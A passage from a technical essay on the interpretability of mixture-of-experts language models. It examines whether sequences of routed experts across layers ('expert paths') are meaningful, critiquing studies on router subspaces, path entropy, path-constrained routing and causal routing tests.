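The evidence so far concerns experts within a single layer, but every token passes through many layers. An expert with several unrelated roles might have one clear role when particular experts run before and after it. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* therefore argues that the natural unit of interpretation is the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than single experts, but did not test this. The direct evidence about paths comes from models with 0.9 to 30 billion parameters. At frontier scale, the only evidence is measurements of how expert selection in one layer relates to selection in the next.

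### From one router to the next

Each expert changes the residual stream that later routers read. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, experts 1 and 3 changed the stream from (0.50, 1.00) to about (1.23, 2.08). Suppose the next layer's router chooses between two experts, A and B, scoring A by the first number and B by the second. It selects B. If the first layer had run only expert 1, with a weight of 1, the stream would have been (1.50, 1.00) and the next router would have selected A. In a real model, attention also changes the stream between the two routers.

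Expert selections in neighbouring layers are clearly related. *Exploiting Inter-Layer Expert Affinity for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Model Inference* (2024) found this in a model with 12 MoE layers of 32 experts. Yu, Guan and colleagues measured it in *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025), using more than 24,000 requests to four models with 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They ranked each layer's experts by how likely each was to run after a given expert in the previous layer. The top 20% accounted for 50% of the probability in DeepSeek-V3, 56% in Kimi K2, 65% in Qwen3-235B and 77% in Llama 4 Maverick.

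Paths can still be hard to predict with these figures. The top 20% of DeepSeek-V3's experts is about 51 experts. If they share half the probability equally and the other 205 share the rest equally, the next selection is as uncertain as an even draw from about 205 experts. Some of the concentration also comes from experts that are selected often regardless of which experts ran before them, which Yu and colleagues saw in their data. Comparing the figures with how often each expert is selected overall would separate this effect from the influence of earlier experts.

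A correlation between expert selections in different layers also doesn't show that the earlier expert caused the later selection. Two routers that receive similar vectors will make related selections even if the expert between them adds almost nothing to the vector.

### What the router can and cannot read

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey separate the part of a token's vector that affects routing from the part that doesn't. A linear router ignores many directions of change, as in the earlier OLMoE example, namely those at right angles to every row of $W_r$. They find the ignored component with a singular value decomposition, which gives a set of perpendicular directions $V$ that span the rows of the router matrix:

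$$W_r = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad x_{\text{read}} = VV^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{unread}} = x - x_{\text{read}}, \qquad W_r\,x_{\text{unread}} = 0$$

Suppose a router has two experts, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and receives the vector (2, 1, 5). The experts' scores are 2 and 3. The readable part of the vector is (2, 1, 0), and the unreadable part is (0, 0, 5), because changing the 5 doesn't affect either score. The selected expert still receives the whole vector, so the unreadable part can affect its output.

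Ye and colleagues applied this to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and 32 to 128 experts per layer. They trained probes on each part to predict the top-scoring expert in the same layer and in the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the vector | Top expert in the current layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

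The 99% is a check on the method, since the readable part determines the selection. The more informative result is that the part a router can't read predicts the next layer's selection much better than the part it reads, which predicts it poorly. Ye and colleagues infer that experts transform this unreadable content into the next layer's routing signal.

The probes don't establish that last step. They used the vector from before the current layer's experts ran, when it already contained much of the information about the next selection. The next router may use directions that the current router doesn't. The unreadable part also predicts the current selection with 67% accuracy, although it can't affect that selection, so high accuracy here isn't evidence of a causal role. The readable part predicts the next selection with 35% accuracy, far above the 1 to 3% expected from guessing evenly among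 32 to 128 experts, though Ye and colleagues describe it as containing almost no information about that selection.

They also compared each part's direction in neighbouring layers. The unreadable parts had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90, and the readable parts were much less similar. They describe this as a control signal that rotates from layer to layer while content accumulates. But much of the contrast could arise even if the residual stream never changed. In gpt-oss-20b, each router reads at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions. If two routers read random 32-dimensional subspaces of the same vector, the readable parts would have a similarity of about 0.01 and the unreadable parts about 0.99. Low similarity therefore shows that the routers read different directions, but it doesn't show that the experts rewrote the signal between one router and the next.

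Ye and colleagues also found that, in all six models, the unreadable part contained more information than the readable part about a token's language, identity and position. The difference was largest in the middle layers and smaller in the earliest and final ones. The readable part of gpt-oss-20b has only about 1% of the dimensions, so it would probably contain less information about almost anything. Ye and colleagues report no comparison with a random subspace of the same size. But size alone can't explain why the difference changes with depth, because the readable part's size hardly varies between layers of one model.

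The readable part may be larger in other models. A router with $N$ experts can read up to $N$ dimensions, which is 6% of the vector in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 12.5% in Kimi K3. K3's routers could therefore respond to more properties of a token at once, including its identity or language.

The dimensions with the largest activations tend to have the largest router weights, with a correlation of about 0.6. When Ye and colleagues trained probes on only the 2% of dimensions with the largest activations, accuracy in predicting the top expert was 47 to 61% across the layers they list for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only 31 to 41% for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Both models select 8 of 128 experts, so the number of experts doesn't explain the difference. Routing in the larger model seems to depend less on a few dominant dimensions, possibly because of its size, but the models also differ in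 training and design.

### Tokens that share a path

A path can be more specific than any expert on it. Suppose a layer has 32 experts and each handles 20 unrelated topics, for a total of 640. If the next layer divides the same topics among its own 32 experts in an unrelated way, there are 1,024 possible pairs of experts. A topic then shares its pair with an average of 0.6 other topics, compared with 19 in a single expert. After a third layer, the average falls to about 0.02. Mixed experts like those Lasy and colleagues describe could therefore form coherent paths, provided that successive layers divide the topics differently.

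Ye and colleagues looked for such paths by running gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text. They recorded each token's top-scoring expert in layers 8 to 16 and grouped tokens with identical nine-layer paths. One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and the Chinese words for exhibition. Another contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents, and a third contained words for sugar, cholesterol and fat in three languages. They say these examples represent thousands of similarly coherent groups.

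Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, paths. If every path were equally likely, only about 1.4 pairs among 10 million tokens would share a path, so shared paths on this scale are not a coincidence. But the study doesn't report what share of the tokens belong to coherent groups. For example, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens would cover 1% of the sample, and the other 99% might have paths that occur only once.

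The groups are also coherent partly because of how they are defined. Two tokens share a path only if their vectors fall in the same region of the space in nine successive layers, so their vectors are probably similar, and similar vectors usually represent similar things. Almost any fine division of the space would group related tokens. Researchers could test this by leaving the model's routing unchanged, scoring the tokens in each layer with a random matrix the same size as the router, and grouping them by the highest-scoring row in each layer. If these groups were just as coherent, the coherence would come from the vectors, not from what the routers had learned.

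In a related comparison, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters in each layer using the readable part, the unreadable part or the full vector. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. An automated judge rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three cases, but groups based on the readable part contained more varied tokens. A sample of ten tokens from one of these groups contained an average of 4.3 different tokens, compared with 1.1 for the unreadable part and 1.4 for the full vector.

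This supports the view that the part of the vector the router reads groups words by something other than their spelling. It does not show that paths are easier to interpret, because the groups from the full vector passed the same test. The 4.3 figure also describes clusters of continuous vectors, not tokens with identical expert paths. A random 32-dimensional part of the vector might mix different words too, because it preserves less detail about each word. The judge would then have to determine whether those mixtures were less coherent than the ones from the part the router reads.

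The colon example avoids the problem of spelling because the token stays the same. Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the colon's three uses form different bundles in the plot. However, the type annotations come from code and the introductory colons come from ordinary prose, so the paths could reflect the kind of text as well as the colon's function. Tracing the colon in a time written inside a code comment would help separate the two. The plot also doesn't show whether the full path distinguishes the three uses better than a single layer would.

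### Path-Constrained MoE

If useful paths are few, developers could design models to have fewer paths. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) tried this by making several consecutive layers share one set of router weights. The residual stream changes gradually, so a shared router tends to make similar selections in each of those layers. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a training penalty that encourages tokens to follow coherent paths.

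The path measurements come from models with 0.9 billion parameters, 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. Gu and colleagues recorded the top expert in every layer for 7.18 million tokens and calculated the entropy of the resulting paths, the same measure of spread that *ST-MoE* used for its placeholder tokens. An entropy of $H$ bits is what an even spread over $2^H$ paths would give.

| Measurement | Separate routers | Routers shared by blocks of four layers |
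|---|---|---|
| Path entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Equivalent number of equally common paths | 4.8 million | 2.3 million |
| Distinct paths observed | 6.26 million | 5.11 million |
| Same expert in adjacent layers, after matching | 62% | 85.6% |

Expert numbers are arbitrary within each layer, so for the last row Gu and colleagues first renumbered the experts so that those that often ran on the same tokens in adjacent layers had the same number. If all 16 experts were used equally and selections in adjacent layers were unrelated, about 6% of tokens would keep the same number, or slightly more after this renumbering. The 62% figure therefore shows that selections in adjacent layers are strongly dependent even when each layer has its own router. This conflicts with an informal derivation in the paper, which treats the selections of separate routers as nearly independent.

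Gu and colleagues describe tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths, but the fraction would be small whatever the router did. With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, there are about $10^{29}$ possible paths, and a sample of 7.18 million tokens can contain at most 7.18 million of them. With separate routers, the sample contained 6.26 million different paths. At least 5.3 million of these must have occurred only once, so at least about three quarters of the tokens had a path that no other token in the sample followed.

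The entropy has the same limitation. Its maximum for a sample of this size is $\log_2(7{,}180{,}000) \approx 22.8$ bits, just above the measured 22.20, so the true figure could be much higher. If each selection depended only on the previous layer, and tokens that changed experts spread evenly over the other 15, a 62% chance of keeping the same expert would give an entropy of about 60 bits, and an 85.6% chance about 31 bits. These assumptions are too simple for a real model, but they show that the measured 22.20 bits may mostly reflect the sample size. Sharing routers may also have reduced the number of paths by much more than the published one-bit difference suggests.

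Some common paths mostly handle one recognisable kind of token. Gu and colleagues show word clouds for paths dominated by punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. They found such paths both when layers had separate routers and when they shared them. The word clouds show only each path's most frequent tokens, so they don't show whether context affects which path a token takes.

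In another experiment, the team trained a model with shared routers for 5,000 of 400,000 steps, identified its most frequent paths, then continued training with only those paths available. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without a restriction. The model doesn't need millions of paths to reach its usual benchmark scores. Many of the differences between paths in an unrestricted model may have little effect on what it can do, although benchmarks could miss abilities that depend on rare paths.

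An auditor could feasibly label five hundred paths. But the experts adapted to the restriction as training continued, so an existing large model might not work with so few paths. Each path would also have to cover a much wider range of text than the groups in gpt-oss-20b do, which might make it polysemantic again.

Shared routers also made the model less dependent on which expert handled a token. When Gu and colleagues randomly permuted the experts in every layer, perplexity rose by 5,328% with separate routers and 237% with shared ones. In the previous section, random routing in one layer at a time lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but such small losses evidently don't imply that a whole path is dispensable. The smaller rise in perplexity with shared routers could also mean that their experts are more interchangeable, in which case a cleaner path would be weaker evidence of what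 each expert contributes.

The design improved performance at both sizes tested. At 16 billion parameters, the average score over 12 benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 50.3%. The team did not report path entropy for that model, so there is no evidence about whether paths become more or less concentrated as model size increases.

### Paths in larger models

If researchers record one expert per layer, there are $N^L$ possible paths. The table below gives this number for a nine-layer window and for all routed layers.

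| Model | $N$ | $L$ | Paths over nine layers | Paths over all routed layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 24 | $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 16 | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 48 | $9.2 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{101}$ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 58 | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{139}$ |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 92 | $3.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{271}$ |

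The gpt-oss-20b experiment had about 3.5 million possible paths for every token in its sample. To keep that ratio over nine layers of K3, researchers would need about $10^{20}$ tokens. Gu and colleagues put a typical large training run at about $10^{13}$ tokens. Models use paths very unevenly, so the number they commonly use is far below the maximum, but no one seems to have measured it in a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 or K3.

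Rare paths are a problem because a description is useful only if an auditor can test it on new text. If most tokens follow paths that no earlier token has followed, a catalogue of labelled paths won't cover them. A catalogue of K3's experts would need 82,432 entries, but every token would pass through experts listed in it.

Longer paths also separate tokens that the model may treat alike. Suppose two tokens play the same role and have a 90% chance of sharing a top expert in each layer, independently of the other layers. They would share the whole path 39% of the time over nine layers, 0.6% of the time over Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers, and about 0.006% of the time over K3's 92 routed layers. A larger $N$ could make this worse, because more experts will score close to the highest and a small change in the vector can change which comes first.

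Shorter windows or groups of similar paths would reduce these problems. In K3, however, two layers already allow about 800,000 pairs of experts, almost as many as four layers of gpt-oss-20b. A window short enough for every path to recur often may also be too short to separate the unrelated roles of its experts. The right balance probably depends on the model, and researchers would have to find it using text that they did not use to build the groups.

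A top-1 path records only one of the $K$ experts selected in each layer, leaving out three in gpt-oss-20b, seven in DeepSeek-V3 and fifteen in K3. This hardly matters for identifying a token. Antoine and colleagues found that using all the selected experts instead of the top one raised accuracy in predicting parts of speech by at most 0.03 in any of their six models. It matters more for explaining what the model computes, because a top-1 path may omit most of the routed output. If K3's top expert received twice the average weight, the other fifteen would still receive seven eighths of the total.

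In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) kept the router's selections fixed in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B and measured the effect of adding the selected experts in order of rank. Adding a lower-ranked expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, even though the experts overlapped considerably in the vector space they covered. The other 15 comparisons were inconclusive.

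Recording every selected expert would avoid the omission, but exact matches would become much rarer. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, which gives about $10^{41}$ possible sequences over nine layers. A single layer of K3 has about $7 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets. Researchers would have to compare paths by how much they overlap, and the result would depend on the threshold they chose.

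### Whether the path affects the prediction

Even if the tokens that follow a path form a perfectly coherent group, the path might not be the reason the model treats them alike. The tokens have similar vectors, so the model might make similar predictions for them if they followed another path.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* provides a limited causal test in four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. It changed one token's set of experts in one layer and ran the rest of the model as usual. For each token, it tried 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. It compared the model's probabilities for the actual next token in correct solutions to mathematics problems.

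The paper calls a token "confident" if the average probability under the alternative sets of experts is above 90% and "fragile" if it is 50% or less. In the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 79% of tokens were confident and 7% were fragile. In the other three models, 53 to 72% were confident. For confident tokens, the model still gave the same next word a high probability with other sets of experts, so the prediction did not require the exact path through that layer.

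On fragile tokens, the best of 33 expert sets gave the next token a probability 12 to 25 percentage points higher than the router's own set did. In the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap was 11 points. The selection of experts can therefore matter a good deal, but these gaps overstate the effect of a typical change because they use only the best set. On confident tokens, the gaps were at most 0.4 points in the four models. This is partly a result of the sorting, since a probability already close to 100% has little room to rise.

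The experiment doesn't settle whether whole paths matter, because it changed only one layer at a time. Effects might build up over many layers, as they did when Gu and colleagues permuted the experts throughout a model. Effects from different layers might also combine fairly simply. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's one-neuron experts, steering towards two experts caused much less interference when the two were in separate layers, though full-width experts could behave differently.

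Ye and colleagues suggest changing the readable part of the vector to steer routing. This would not isolate the path, because the selected experts also receive the readable part and might respond to the change directly. A better test would leave the vector alone and override the selection. For example, researchers could force a colon in a time of day through the experts that usually handle colons in type annotations, in every middle layer. As a control, they could force it along the path of another colon in a time of day. If only the first change made the model more likely to continue with a word such as "int" or "string", the path would have helped determine how the model used the colon. If neither did, the path would be a useful record of the token's context but not a part of the model that an auditor could inspect or remove in place of an expert.
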